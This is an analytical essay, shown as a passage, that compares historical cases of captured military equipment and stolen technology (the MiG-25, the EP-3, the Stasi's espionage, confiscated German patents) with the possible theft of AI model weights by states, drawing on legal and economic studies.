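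At Hyakuri the specialists could connect electrical power and test whole systems, and by the end of the month they were working round the clock. They planned to tie the aircraft down and run its engines, and they scheduled an engine test for 2 October. The Americans had also asked to measure the heat of the exhaust and how strongly the aircraft reflected radar. Both measurements would have helped the designers of missiles and radars meant to find it. According to a DIA report of 30 September in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, the plan left out both measurements for lack of time. The plan also left out work that would have needed long laboratory tests.

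Some officials proposed sending one of the engines to Ohio. The Japanese responded favourably, but the American ambassador had serious reservations. Sending an engine there would have been hard to reconcile with Japan's claim to be conducting its own investigation.

The length of the examination depended partly on the diplomatic calendar. Zentaro Kosaka, who had just replaced Miyazawa as foreign minister, was due to meet his Soviet counterpart, Andrei Gromyko, in New York at the end of September. Japanese officials told the American embassy that direct American access would almost certainly have to end on the day of the meeting. After that, American experts could still advise Japanese technicians and examine parts elsewhere. The officials pointed out that Western European governments had returned most Soviet-bloc aircraft within a month.

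Kissinger replied that in the same cases the Europeans had usually examined the aircraft thoroughly before returning them, had given Americans almost immediate access, and had sometimes kept many of the components. He argued that Japan could therefore satisfy Moscow by promising to return the MiG, without naming an early date or shutting the Americans out. Both governments accepted that the aircraft would go back, but they disagreed about how much the Americans could learn first.

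### Gromyko's pressure and the return

Gromyko told Kosaka in New York that Japan had acted as if the two countries were at war and had offered the aircraft as a prize to American militarists. He challenged Japan to a contest of pressure and demanded to know exactly when and how it would return the MiG. He added that the Soviet Union had always returned stray American aircraft quickly, in one case the next day.

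One of his examples, an American aircraft that strayed across the border from Turkey in 1970, was misleading. According to a State Department cable, it was an unarmed light aircraft carrying two American generals, and Soviet authorities had held it and its passengers for three weeks. The department gave Japanese diplomats this account so that they could answer him.

Kosaka was also misleading when he told Gromyko that Japan had accepted only the American help it needed to move the aircraft, under Japanese direction. By then Americans had spent days examining the MiG's structure, engines and electronics.

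Soviet pressure harmed Japan. News agencies reported that Soviet vessels had seized six Japanese fishing boats since the defection. A cable in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *MIG-25 Incident (4)* records that Kosaka told Kissinger he expected more seizures, the suspension of regular talks between foreign ministers and the postponement of a visit by a Soviet leader, whether or not Japan returned the aircraft promptly. Togo, a Japanese official who dealt with Soviet affairs, thought Gromyko was blustering to speed up the return and that the incident would have little lasting effect. A few hours before the New York meeting, the Soviet ambassador in Tokyo had signed an agreement on whaling quotas.

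On 29 September Japan told the Soviet ambassador that it was ready to return the aircraft. It claimed to have kept its search for evidence of the airspace violation as short as possible, out of consideration for Soviet-Japanese friendship. Two days later, according to a news report kept by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, Prime Minister Takeo Miki criticised Moscow for attacking Japan instead of apologising, and called a complete examination natural under international practice.

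Japan planned to hand over the MiG in mid-October, but the encyclopedia article *Defection of Viktor Belenko* dates the shipment to 15 November. The Soviet Union sent a freighter to the port of Hitachi, according to Time's *Intelligence Bonanza or Bust*. The CIA's *Former Soviet Pilot Viktor Belenko's Military Identity Document* reports that Japan delivered the aircraft in 30 crates. Plexiglas windows in the crates showed the contents.

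Japan then wanted compensation for damage at the airport and for transport, reportedly about $40,000. The Soviet Union complained of missing parts and reportedly asked for $10 million. Neither government is known to have paid.

Soviet pressure probably shortened the examination and prevented the Americans from running some tests, but it did not stop the examination or get the aircraft back early. Japan held the MiG for about ten weeks, longer than the month it had cited as normal in Western Europe.

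### What the examination changed

In its first report, the DIA found "no surprising technological advancements" and generally confirmed earlier American assessments. The results for the MiG-15 and MiG-21 were similar, but some of the errors in the estimates mattered.

| Feature of the MiG-25 | Earlier American estimate | New information |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed at high altitude with missiles | Mach 2.80 | Mach 2.83, according to Belenko |
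| Top speed at high altitude without missiles | Mach 3.0 | Mach 3.0, according to Belenko |
| Speed limit at sea level | 540 knots | 640 knots, according to Belenko |
| Peak power of the radar's main band | 200 kilowatts | Roughly 600 to 800 kilowatts |

Analysts had worked out the aircraft's shape from photographs of a reconnaissance version in East Germany, and from the shape they inferred a good deal about its speed at altitude. They could not tell from the photographs what materials lay under the paint. Much of the skin and the main wing structure turned out to be welded steel, which probably explained why the aircraft could fly faster at sea level than they had thought.

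The radar used miniature vacuum tubes, which Western newspapers took as proof of backwardness, but it was three to four times as powerful as analysts had estimated. It also worked in two frequency bands, so if an opponent jammed only the main band, it could still measure the target's distance in the other. The examiners found no sign that it could pick out a low-flying aircraft against the ground.

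Public opinion changed more than the intelligence estimates did. Early press reports had called the aircraft the world's most powerful fighter. By 14 October the columnist Joseph Harsch was calling it a "Potemkin village", because Soviet designers had built it to catch the B-70, a high-flying American bomber that never entered service. Harsch was right that it was a poor defence against low-flying bombers, but the Soviet air defence force had also assigned it to intercept the SR-71, an even higher and faster American reconnaissance aircraft.

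Belenko was also a source of intelligence. American intelligence reports from those weeks, which apparently drew on his debriefing, describe how Soviet pilots planned each flight, how few of their regiments were ready for combat, and how a MiG-25 would attack an SR-71, which could succeed only from head on. The CIA debriefed him for months, and he stayed in the United States after Japan returned the aircraft to the Soviet Union.

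The Soviet Union also had to assume that its rivals now understood the MiG-25, even though it got the aircraft back. So in November 1976 it ordered an improved version with a new radar that could find targets below the plane.

### The American EP-3 in China

In 2001 the United States demanded that China return a US Navy EP-3, a propeller-driven aircraft that collects radio and radar signals. On 1 April the EP-3 had collided with a Chinese fighter about 70 miles off the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The damaged EP-3 made an emergency landing at a military airfield on Hainan without clearance, and China detained its crew of 24 for 11 days.

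The crew had about 40 minutes, before and just after landing, to destroy secret material. They threw some of it out of the aircraft, tore up papers and attacked equipment with an axe. A Navy and National Security Agency team later assessed the damage in a report that was leaked by Edward Snowden and published by journalists in 2017. The team found the destruction incomplete and criticised the crew's lack of training for it. Losing the cipher keys did limited harm because the United States could replace them. The investigators worried more about equipment and data that could show China which of its signals the Americans could collect and interpret. China could then change how it communicated, and the United States could not remedy that as quickly.

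The crew came home after the United States sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the landing without verbal clearance. The aircraft took much longer to return. American officials wanted to repair it and fly it out, but China refused. American contractors cut it into large pieces, and a chartered Russian-built transport carried away the last pieces on 3 July. China asked for about $1 million for its costs. The United States offered $34,567, which China rejected.

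The Chinese government has not published what its specialists learned from the EP-3. They had the aircraft for three months, and the American assessment assumed they would study whatever had survived. Refusing to let it fly out spared the government the sight of an American spy plane taking off from Chinese soil soon after a Chinese pilot's death, but did not obviously gain China more intelligence, because it had already had the aircraft for weeks.

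### Shorter loans and an unclaimed offer

Denmark gave its allies much less time than Japan did. It set a five-day deadline for their covert examination of the Polish MiG-15 on Bornholm, according to a CIA bulletin described by the National Security Archive. Denmark then shipped the aircraft back to Poland. As a small country close to Soviet forces, it had reason to settle the matter before Moscow or Warsaw could turn it into a crisis. Even without test flights, the allies' specialists could see how the aircraft was built.

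The United States was under no such pressure later that year over No Kum Sok's MiG-15. After the test flights, the government offered to return the aircraft to its rightful owner, but nobody claimed it. A claim would have drawn attention to the defection, and one from Moscow or Beijing might have amounted to admitting who was supplying and flying MiGs in Korea. The offer let Washington appear correct at little risk. The aircraft is now in the US Air Force's museum in Ohio.

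In the shortest of these episodes, a Chinese naval vessel picked up an American underwater drone in the South China Sea, off the Philippines, on 15 December 2016, while the ship that had launched it was trying to recover it. The Pentagon described the drone as an unclassified device for measuring temperature and salinity, and demanded it back. China said it had removed an unidentified object that could endanger shipping, and returned the drone five days later. Chinese engineers could have inspected it in that time, but it may not have contained any secrets, since the United States used similar gliders that were commercially available. China more likely wanted to object to American surveys in those waters, and had done so by the time it returned the drone.

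### Equipment that captors destroyed

A captor may destroy equipment to keep it from someone else. Germany surrendered about 150 U-boats in 1945, and the Soviet Union wanted a share of them. Britain, which had nearly lost its Atlantic supply routes to U-boats, wanted to sink as many as possible. At the Potsdam conference the three main Allies agreed to keep no more than 30 and divide them equally "for experimental and technical purposes". Between November 1945 and February 1946 the Royal Navy took 116 others out to sea off north-western Ireland to sink them.

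Sinking the surplus prevented any navy from acquiring a large submarine fleet cheaply. It did not keep the technology secret, because each of the three Allies had samples. These included the Type XXI, a new submarine whose large batteries let it travel unusually fast under water. American and Soviet designers used ideas from its design in their post-war submarines.

The United States went further with Japan's largest submarines, the I-400 class, which were about 400 feet long and could each carry three attack aircraft in a watertight hangar. American crews sailed two of them to Hawaii, where the Navy studied them. In the spring of 1946 the Soviet Union was seeking access to captured Japanese submarines, and the Navy sank both off Oahu within a few days around the start of June. Historians generally attribute the timing to a wish to keep the submarines from Soviet engineers, though the Navy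 had also largely finished with them and had no plan to put them into service. The United States could deny these submarines to the Soviet Union completely because, unlike with the U-boats, no other ally held one.

The Japanese cyclotrons are the clearest case of a captor destroying something for little benefit. A cyclotron accelerates charged particles in a widening spiral for experiments on atomic nuclei. In November 1945 American occupation troops broke up five of them, in Tokyo, Osaka and Kyoto, and dumped parts in the sea. The office of General Leslie Groves, the head of the American atomic bomb project, had drafted the order in Washington. It was meant to prevent Japanese work on nuclear weapons.

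But cyclotrons of this kind were research instruments and could not have produced a useful quantity of bomb material. Japanese physicists had hoped to use theirs for biology and medicine, and the occupation authorities had at first given permission. American scientists protested loudly, and Secretary of War Robert Patterson publicly admitted that the order to destroy the cyclotrons had been a mistake. The United States had better cyclotrons, so it had nothing to gain from keeping these, and officials apparently did not ask what they were for.

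### The law on keeping and returning equipment

Under the customary law of war, booty belongs to the capturing state, not to the soldier who finds it. In occupied territory, Article 53 of the Hague Regulations of 1907 lets the occupying army take the enemy state's weapons, vehicles, stores and other movable property that could be useful in military operations. The army can also seize some private property, including communications equipment and munitions, but must return it and settle compensation when peace comes.

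The distinction between state and private property would matter for frontier models, because private companies own most of them. An army that overran a company's data centre might be allowed to use what it found there but be required to return it later. How these rules would apply to model weights is unsettled. A government that steals weights in peacetime cannot rely on these rules, which apply only during armed conflict and occupation.

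Outside war, the default rule is sovereign immunity. A warship or other government ship on non-commercial service remains under the exclusive authority of its own state, and other states may not board or seize it without permission. The Pentagon relied on this principle for the underwater drone. North Korea still holds USS Pueblo, which shows that immunity does little for an owner that cannot enforce it.

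The law on military aircraft is less clear. The Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on international aviation, forbids them to fly over or land in another country without permission. In 2001 the United States argued that its EP-3 had landed in distress and kept its immunity, so China had no right to board it. China answered that the aircraft had caused the collision and then landed illegally. The United States had not treated immunity as an obstacle in 1976, when it pressed Japan to let Americans examine the MiG-25. The cases differ because Belenko was defecting, while the EP-3 crew had no other safe place to land. But both governments took the view of the law that suited them as captor or owner, and neither dispute reached a court.

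In a 2026 article for the Lieber Institute, Samuel White argues that this body of law rests on an idea of property that fits military AI badly. The numbers in a trained model reflect years of observations and training, so a state that captures one gains something closer to another army's experience than to its equipment. White thinks existing law is probably broad enough to let a belligerent extract and analyse a model from a captured weapon, but he sees a harder problem in reusing it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. If the captor retrains the model and puts it into a different weapon, the captor may need to carry out a new review, and would learn little from the original owner's.

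White is right that learning matters more than ownership, but this was already true of the MiG-25. Japan never claimed to own the aircraft, and the United States did not need to own it to learn how powerful its radar was. A captured model is new in that its captor can use its trained abilities without anyone understanding it. American engineers had to turn measurements of the MiG into tactics and equipment, whereas a captor can run a model on the first day and need not study it until later, if at all.

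### Return after examination

The cases mostly support the view that captors return equipment after examining it. Kissinger's cable is the strongest evidence because it describes a practice across several European countries, including aircraft that never became famous. He was arguing for more time, so he had a reason to emphasise the thorough examinations, but the Japanese officials who wanted a quick return cited the same cases.

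The time needed to examine equipment does not by itself explain when captors returned it. Soviet authorities kept the American generals' light aircraft for three weeks in 1970, although it carried no cameras or reconnaissance equipment. If Gromyko's claim of a next-day return was true, a captor can give an aircraft back with almost no study. Quick returns leave few records, so the pattern probably looks stronger in the archives than it was.

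A captor has reason to keep equipment as long as another week of study is worth more than another week of trouble with the owner. For the MiG-25, the benefit and the trouble fell to different governments. The United States wanted more tests, while Japan, where the aircraft was held, was losing fishing boats. This helps explain why Japan was in more of a hurry. Denmark's five-day limit fits the same explanation.

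After returning the MiG, its captors could no longer measure its exhaust or radar reflection, and they never had a chance to fly it. A state that returned stolen model weights would lose nothing, because it could keep a copy and run every remaining test on that.

An owner would therefore have to ask for something else, such as money, a promise not to use the model or pass it on, or the deletion of every copy, which it would have to take on trust. It could also ask how the thief got in. An honest answer would be more useful than the returned file, because the owner could fix the weakness before the next theft. But it would also expose the methods, and perhaps the agents, of the government that stole the model, so that government would be less willing to give it than any other concession.

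## Statistical studies and theories of how much taken technology helps

An owner bargaining over stolen technology would want to know how much the theft had helped the other side. This is rarely clear from a single case, because nobody can observe the same country in the same years without the theft. Economists have tried to solve this problem by comparing many industries or firms, only some of which gained or lost technology. In the two episodes with the best records, the takers benefited, but in one the benefit took most of a decade to appear. Sociologists and political scientists have offered two main explanations for such delays. One is that the taker lacks tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by practice and that drawings or manuals do not convey. The other is that it lacks absorptive capacity, the skills, industry and organisation needed to use what it has taken.

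### German patents confiscated in the First World War

German firms received 70 per cent of the patents that the United States granted for synthetic organic compounds between 1900 and 1910. In 1917 Congress let American firms violate enemy-owned patents if this helped the war effort, and a week before the armistice in 1918 it confiscated all such patents. The Chemical Foundation then licensed 727 of the more than 4,500 confiscated chemical patents to 326 American firms.

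Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, tested whether this made American chemists more inventive. The US patent office sorts inventions into narrow subclasses. Moser and Voena counted patents by American inventors in 7,248 chemical subclasses from 1875 to 1939. Of these, 336 included at least one German patent that an American firm had licensed. They then calculated:

effect = (change after the war in licensed subclasses) − (change after the war in other subclasses)

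This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the influence of anything that affected all of chemistry equally, such as import tariffs or better university training. It cannot account for other changes after the war that occurred only in the licensed subclasses.

American inventors obtained about 0.15 more patents a year in each licensed subclass than the comparison predicted, an increase of roughly a quarter on the average subclass's 0.62. Moser and Voena summarise the increase as about 20 per cent. Firms took out most of the licences between 1919 and 1922, but no clear difference appeared until 1927, and the full effect came only in the early 1930s. After 1932 the increase exceeded 40 per cent. Since the patent office took about three years to grant a patent, American inventors were apparently catching up six to nine years after most of the licences.

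The main threat to this result is that American firms chose which patents to license, and they tended to choose fields where they were weak. Before the war, American inventors held half the patents in the subclasses where firms later took licences, compared with 85 per cent across all the subclasses where licences were available. American inventors probably needed longer to catch up in weak fields, so the simple comparison may understate the effect. To correct for this, Moser and Voena used the number of confiscated patents on offer, which the firms did not control, to predict how many licences they took. The estimated gain per licence rose from 0.07 patents a year to 0.31. French inventors, who could not use the licences, showed no increase in the same subclasses. If the wartime absence of German competitors had caused the American gains, the French should have gained too.

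Another check gave weaker results. The patent office lists many patents under several subclasses. When Moser and Voena kept only the subclasses that served as some patent's main category, the estimated increase fell to 8 per cent and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Each additional licence still had a clear effect. The evidence that licensing helped is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate of the effect's size.

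Patents are public, so American chemists could have read the German ones before the war. Confiscation gave them permission to make the products, but they still had to learn how. The Winthrop Chemical Company acquired both the patents and the machinery of the German firm Bayer, but could not work out how to make the 63 drugs it was supposed to sell, because the government had jailed or deported the German supervisors. Du Pont's first batches of indigo dye came out green. In a 1923 court case, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia failed to make a gout drug from a confiscated patent. Some German firms had also deliberately left information out of their patents. BASF's patents on making ammonia detailed the temperatures and pressures but avoided naming the catalysts, and American firms took nearly a decade to reproduce the process.

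Du Pont's later patents suggest that firms' chemists learned to overcome this mainly by making the product themselves. A licence Du Pont held itself had about four times as much effect on its patenting as one held by another American firm, though Moser and Voena caution that Du Pont may have picked licences in fields it already planned to pursue.

The German owners were not obviously worse off. Baten, Bianchi and Moser found that the American licences were associated with a 28 per cent increase in invention in Germany, possibly because German firms faced stronger competition.

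### The Stasi's records of stolen technology

The United States confiscated the German patents publicly, so its firms could hire, advertise and sell openly. East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, worked in secret. Its foreign intelligence branch kept an electronic database of the scientific and technical information that its informants sent from the West, which survived the fall of the regime by luck. The database lists 189,725 items from 2,968 informants between 1968 and 1989, with the date, source and keywords for each.

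State enterprises could order the technology they wanted. In November 1986 the head of Carl Zeiss Jena, an optics and electronics company, asked for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. Informants delivered chip technology and samples in 1988.

Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used the database to estimate how much espionage helped the East German economy. They measured total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital. In a working paper with the same title, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) describe the method:

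1. They took the 2,000 most common keywords and matched as many as they could to 16 industries.
2. For each industry, they added up the items received over three years and divided by the industry's output.
3. They calculated the productivity gap between West and East Germany in each industry.
4. They tested whether the gap narrowed more over the next three years where the Stasi had received more information. They allowed for each industry's usual trend, events that affected every industry, patenting in both countries and the size of the gap at the start.

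According to the published estimate, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War without espionage. The working paper put East German productivity at about 35 per cent of the West German level in 1989, so a 13.3 per cent loss would have reduced it to about 30 per cent. The working paper's own estimate of the loss was only about 6 per cent. The size of the benefit evidently depends a good deal on how the economists set up the calculation.

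The comparison could understate the benefit, because when West German firms invented more, informants had more to steal just as the gap was widening. It could also overstate the benefit, because the Stasi might have concentrated on industries that were about to catch up anyway. Glitz and Meyersson therefore repeated the analysis using only the variation that came from informants already in place in 1970, whose jobs could not reflect later priorities. They did the same with informants who stopped reporting, often perhaps because they had retired or changed jobs. Both versions gave larger effects than the simple comparison. They also found that the amount of stolen information did not predict a narrowing of the productivity gaps between West Germany and 18 other developed countries, with which the Stasi did not share the information.

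A count of items is a crude measure because a trade brochure would count as much as a chip design. From 1980 the Stasi's evaluators graded much of what came in, and called only 2.8 per cent of the graded items "very valuable". Glitz and Meyersson found by far the largest effects for those items. Items graded low in value also seemed to help, while average ones did not, so either the grades or the estimates are very noisy.

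Espionage helped most where East Germany was already close to the West in productivity. In the quarter of observations with the smallest productivity gaps, the estimated effect of each item was about 12 times as large as in the quarter with the widest gaps, where Glitz and Meyersson could not distinguish it from zero. This is the best statistical support for absorptive capacity. The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal introduced that term in 1989 to describe how a firm's own research helps it use other people's. East German engineers who worked with similar machines could presumably understand a stolen design and had the equipment to apply it.

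About two thirds of the items that Glitz and Meyersson could match to an industry were about computers and electronics. West German productivity in that industry was still 4.8 times the East German level in 1972 and 5.2 times in 1989. Glitz and Meyersson estimate in their working paper that the ratio would have reached 6.6 without espionage.

Domestic research seems to have suffered, as industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. In the working paper, a one-standard-deviation increase in stolen information (1.4 items per million euros of output) was associated with a fall in patenting equal to about half the average rate. Patents are an imperfect measure of research, because an engineer who adapted a stolen design might have avoided patenting it. But managers who could order a Western design had less reason to pay for developing their own. OODA Loop,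 a security news site, quotes Meyersson as calling espionage "a way to keep up" and not a strategy for becoming a world leader.

Historians have been more critical of the Stasi. Kristie Macrakis, who wrote a history of its technical espionage, thought the approach stopped working when East Germany tried to make advanced memory chips. Zatlin's *Out of Sight* follows Gerhardt Ronneberger, one of the Stasi's most capable spies, and argues that the agency wasted considerable time and resources on his case. Both accounts are compatible with the statistics, because an agency can waste most of its effort and still gain from a few good items, as the Stasi's own grades suggest it did.

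The results may not fully apply to other countries. *The benefits of industrial espionage*, a summary from the Barcelona School of Economics, lists three reasons: East Germany had a planned economy, Western embargoes kept it from buying much of what it stole, and spying methods have changed. A country that can buy a product or hire its designers gains less from stealing the plans.

### How much theft costs the owner

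*Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) measures the damage to American companies, using 164 publicly known attempts to steal their business secrets for foreign beneficiaries, about 80 per cent of them in China. It compares each targeted firm with others in its industry before and after the attempt. Revenue and research spending at the targeted firms fell by roughly 40 per cent within five years.

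Thieves often pick industry leaders, and leaders might have declined anyway. Kao and Tadepalli therefore looked at failed attempts, such as when police arrested the thief before he could hand anything over. Firms in those cases suffered no similar decline. This is a good check, though firms that stop a theft may also be better managed than others. In an earlier draft, Kao and Tadepalli (2025) are more cautious about research spending than about revenue, because the difference between successful and failed thefts was statistically clear only for revenue.

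Kao and Tadepalli's estimates for whole industries are shakier. They found that American exports in targeted sectors fell by 40 per cent over ten years, but in a draft three months earlier they had put the fall at 60 per cent. Either figure seems very large for the effect of known thefts from a few firms. They found no sign that Chinese exports gained, but Chinese exports also rose in sectors where thefts had failed, so it is hard to tell what would have happened without the thefts. Export figures also leave out sales within China, where a firm with stolen technology might replace American imports first. In most cases they could not identify a company that received the secrets, so they could not measure the thieves' gains directly. Their data also cover only thefts that were detected and reported.

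Revenue losses were greatest in industries that spent relatively little on research. Kao and Tadepalli's explanation is that a stolen secret matters less where firms replace their technology quickly. If so, an AI developer whose model is stolen might lose less than the owner of a pigment formula that stays useful for decades, provided the developer keeps improving its models fast enough. The argument covers only commercial losses, not what a hostile government might do with the model.

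### Tacit knowledge in nuclear weapons design

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, is the best-known application of the idea of tacit knowledge to weapons. It draws on the history of several countries' bomb programmes and on interviews with designers at Los Alamos and its American rival, Livermore.

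Physicists who planned the first bomb expected its design to be fairly easy once they had the uranium or plutonium. Los Alamos opened in 1943 with plans for a modest scientific staff but grew to employ thousands. If written knowledge were enough, later programmes should have been much quicker. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and knew the plutonium bomb in detail, but Britain took almost six years from its decision in January 1947 to build one to its first test in October 1952. The designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed said computer programs could not settle whether a new design would work. Designers also needed judgement, which newcomers developed over years of working with experienced colleagues.

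MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded from this that if every designer retired without training a successor, some of the ability to design bombs would disappear even though the documents remained, and a state that wanted bombs would partly have to reinvent them. They accepted that this would be easier the second time, since the new designers would know that a bomb was possible and would have far better computers.

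The timing of the programmes is weak evidence that design depends on tacit knowledge. Britain also had to build reactors and a plant to separate plutonium, and as in the Soviet programme, this work might have determined the schedule even if the designers had known everything from the start. The interviews address design more directly, but American nuclear testing was ending in the early 1990s, so the designers had reason to emphasise skills that their laboratories might lose. MacKenzie and Spinardi's case is strongest on a narrower point, that even people with excellent documents had to repeat much of the work before they trusted the result.

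### Why modern weapons may be harder to imitate

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), the political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued that imitation has become harder over the past century. They thought the common scholarly assumption that a country behind the leader can copy cheaply and skip the leader's mistakes was roughly true only when weapons were simpler and used the same skills as civilian industry. A modern fighter has far more components, and engineers discover how these affect one another only through testing. The F-4 Phantom of the late 1950s ran on about a thousand lines of software, and the F-22 stealth fighter on 1.7 million. The knowledge of how to make everything work together is spread across large organisations, so a spy cannot collect it from any one person or file.

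They compared two attempts at imitation. Britain's HMS Dreadnought, a battleship with steam turbines and a new arrangement of heavy guns, entered service in December 1906 and made older battleships obsolete. Germany's first equivalent entered service less than three years later. That ship still used an older type of steam engine, but German shipyards and steelmakers already had most of the skills needed, and they soon built ships that could fight the British on roughly equal terms.

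China's J-20 stealth fighter took much longer. The F-22 entered service in 2005 and the J-20 in 2017, although China had advantages that Germany lacked, including computer espionage and foreign suppliers. A Chinese businessman, Su Bin, pleaded guilty in 2016 to helping hackers steal data on American military aircraft. Gilli and Gilli judged that the J-20 was still less stealthy than the F-22, and it used Russian engines because China could not yet make good enough ones.

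China's slower imitation may reflect its weaker starting point as well as the greater complexity of the weapon. Germany in 1906 was one of the world's leading industrial powers, whereas China in the 1990s, when work on the J-20 began, was poor and had never built a modern fighter engine of its own in quantity.

China's progress since 2019 is harder for the theory to explain. China now builds J-20s in large numbers with Chinese engines. Two new tailless Chinese combat aircraft appeared in flight in December 2024. In November 2025 China commissioned an aircraft carrier with electromagnetic catapults, which only the US Navy had put into service before. Anyone who read the 2019 article as a forecast of lasting American superiority would have been too confident.

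The paper's defenders can answer that its title includes the word "yet". Gilli and Gilli claimed that stolen data would not let China catch up cheaply or quickly, not that it could never catch up. China spent decades training engineers, building test facilities and paying for failed engines, as their theory predicts a successful imitator must. This reply is fair, but it makes the theory difficult to test. A slow imitator would confirm it, and so would a successful one whose success was expensive, so the history of one country cannot settle the matter. A better test would estimate how long the same programme would have taken without the stolen data, as Glitz and Meyersson tried to do for East German industry. Nobody has published such an estimate for the J-20.

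### German science after 1945

The Allies took documents, hardware and people from defeated Germany, sometimes from the same project, which makes their value easier to compare. American and British teams visited German factories and laboratories, photographed their papers and published thousands of reports that any company could buy. In *Taking Nazi Technology* (2019), the historian Douglas O'Reagan argued that these reports disappointed many readers. Companies found that they also needed to talk to the Germans who had run the processes, much as Winthrop had needed Bayer's supervisors a generation earlier.

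The United States shipped home parts for about 100 V-2 ballistic missiles, tons of documents that German engineers had hidden in a mine, and more than 100 of the engineers themselves, led by Wernher von Braun. The engineers helped American crews launch V-2s in New Mexico from 1946. They then designed a new missile, the Redstone, and a modified Redstone put the first American satellite into orbit in 1958.

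The Soviet Union got the main V-2 factory, but the Americans had already taken most of the complete missiles and got more of the senior engineers. In October 1946 it moved more than 2,000 German specialists from various industries to the Soviet Union, many without their consent. The rocket engineers among them helped to launch V-2s in 1947, and a Soviet-built copy flew successfully the next year. But Soviet officials kept these Germans on an island in a lake, away from the most important new work, and sent them home in the early 1950s. The Soviet Union still launched a satellite four months before the United States did. Its own rocket engineers, led by Sergei Korolev, had learned what the Germans could teach them and then gone further. A captor with strong engineers could therefore succeed without taking the best people, given a few years of help from others.

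France hired Hermann Oestrich, who had led jet engine development at BMW, along with many of his team. They developed the Atar engine, which powered French fighters for decades. Because the team was used to working together, France also gained some of the organisational knowledge that Gilli and Gilli think a spy cannot collect.

Gernot Zippe's career shows how much technical knowledge one person could carry. Zippe, an Austrian engineer captured by the Red Army, helped develop a fast-spinning centrifuge for enriching uranium in the Soviet Union. The Soviets released him in 1956 without his notes, and between 1958 and 1960 he rebuilt the machine from memory at the University of Virginia. American researchers had been working on centrifuges for years, but theirs were more complicated and less practical.

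*German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014), by Moser, Voena and Fabian Waldinger, estimates what people contribute, though it studies chemists who fled Nazi Germany, not captured specialists. American patenting rose by 31 per cent in the émigrés' fields compared with the fields of German chemists who did not come to the United States. This is somewhat more than the gain from the confiscated patents, but the two figures cover different decades and comparison groups, so they do not show that people are worth more than patents. The émigrés also joined an American chemical industry that had spent the 1920s learning from German inventions.

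### Applying the theories to model weights

Copying model weights removes the obstacles in these theories that come from making a physical object, but leaves others in place.

| Obstacle | With a captured weapon | With stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | The captor may lack the right alloy, fuel or plutonium | None needed to copy the file |
| Tolerances | Small errors in a part can ruin its performance | Every copy is exact |
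| Production | The captor needs factories and suppliers | Copying takes almost no effort |
| Equipment to run it | Fuel, spare parts and bases | Large numbers of advanced chips, with power and cooling |
| Skilled users | Pilots and mechanics | Engineers who can run a large model efficiently and build it into other systems |
| The next generation | Designers with years of experience | Researchers, training data, algorithmic insights and still more chips |

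The long delays that Moser and Voena found are therefore a poor guide to how soon a captor could use a stolen model. American firms spent the 1920s learning to make German chemicals, but a captor with the right chips and competent engineers could run the model almost at once, the way users of the Soviet bloc's Ryad computers ran IBM's software.

The delays are more relevant to building a successor. A captor cannot tell from a finished model which training methods its developers tried and abandoned, how they selected the data, or how they noticed that a training run was going wrong. Researchers learn much of this through practice. If a captor needed several years to learn it, the owner would have replaced the stolen model more than once by then.

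The East German results suggest that theft helps a state build its next model most when the state is already close behind, since its researchers have the absorptive capacity to understand what they are looking at. A state whose own models are poor has the most to gain from simply running the stolen one, provided it has enough chips. A state just behind the leader might gain only a few months' improvement in capability from running it, but could learn more from studying the weights.

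MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument applies less well to model weights than to bombs. Bomb designers' judgement stayed in their heads, whereas training stores a model's skills in its weights, including skills that nobody has written down. Unlike a captured bomb, a model that writes and corrects software can help with the programming and experiments for its successor. A stolen model would supply part of the expertise that a captor lacks, somewhat as Zippe did in Virginia. It would not supply the chips, and it might contain little information about how its developers trained it.

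The fall in East German patenting suggests that relying on stolen technology can weaken a captor's own research, an effect the captor could easily miss. A government that expects to steal each new model may spend less on its own researchers, who would then be less able to use the next stolen model or to manage without one if the owner improved its security. This is not inevitable, because the Soviet Union and China both stole designs while investing heavily in their own engineers. A captor that wanted to build better models could do the same, and could also recruit researchers from the owner's company, who would remember failed experiments that the weights do not record.

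## What has been observed when states and firms obtained rivals' AI models

By early December 2026, no government was publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights. Mitchell's *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse* (2026) reported that Google's security analysts had seen more attempts to copy the company's models by questioning them, but no direct attacks on frontier models. In NSDPI's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025), researchers at the University of Virginia considered whether the Chinese developer DeepSeek had used stolen weights to build the models that made it famous in January 2025. They thought this unlikely because they saw no secondary signs of theft, but they could not rule it out, since probably only the victim would notice.

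Thieves have taken other secrets from AI developers. Early in 2023 a hacker broke into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their technology. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024), the company told its staff but not the public, because the hacker had taken no customer data and seemed to be an individual without government ties. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing documents about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while he was working with Chinese companies. Such documents could help a rival train models, but they don't include a trained model.

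### Leaked weights

People who downloaded leaked models have come closest to a captor's position, since they held weights without the owner's permission. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its Llama language model to approved researchers. About a week later somebody posted them on the message board 4chan. Within days a programmer, Georgi Gerganov, published software that ran the smaller versions on a laptop, and hobbyists soon began fine-tuning the model. Meta sent takedown notices but could not recall the copies. That July it published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use.

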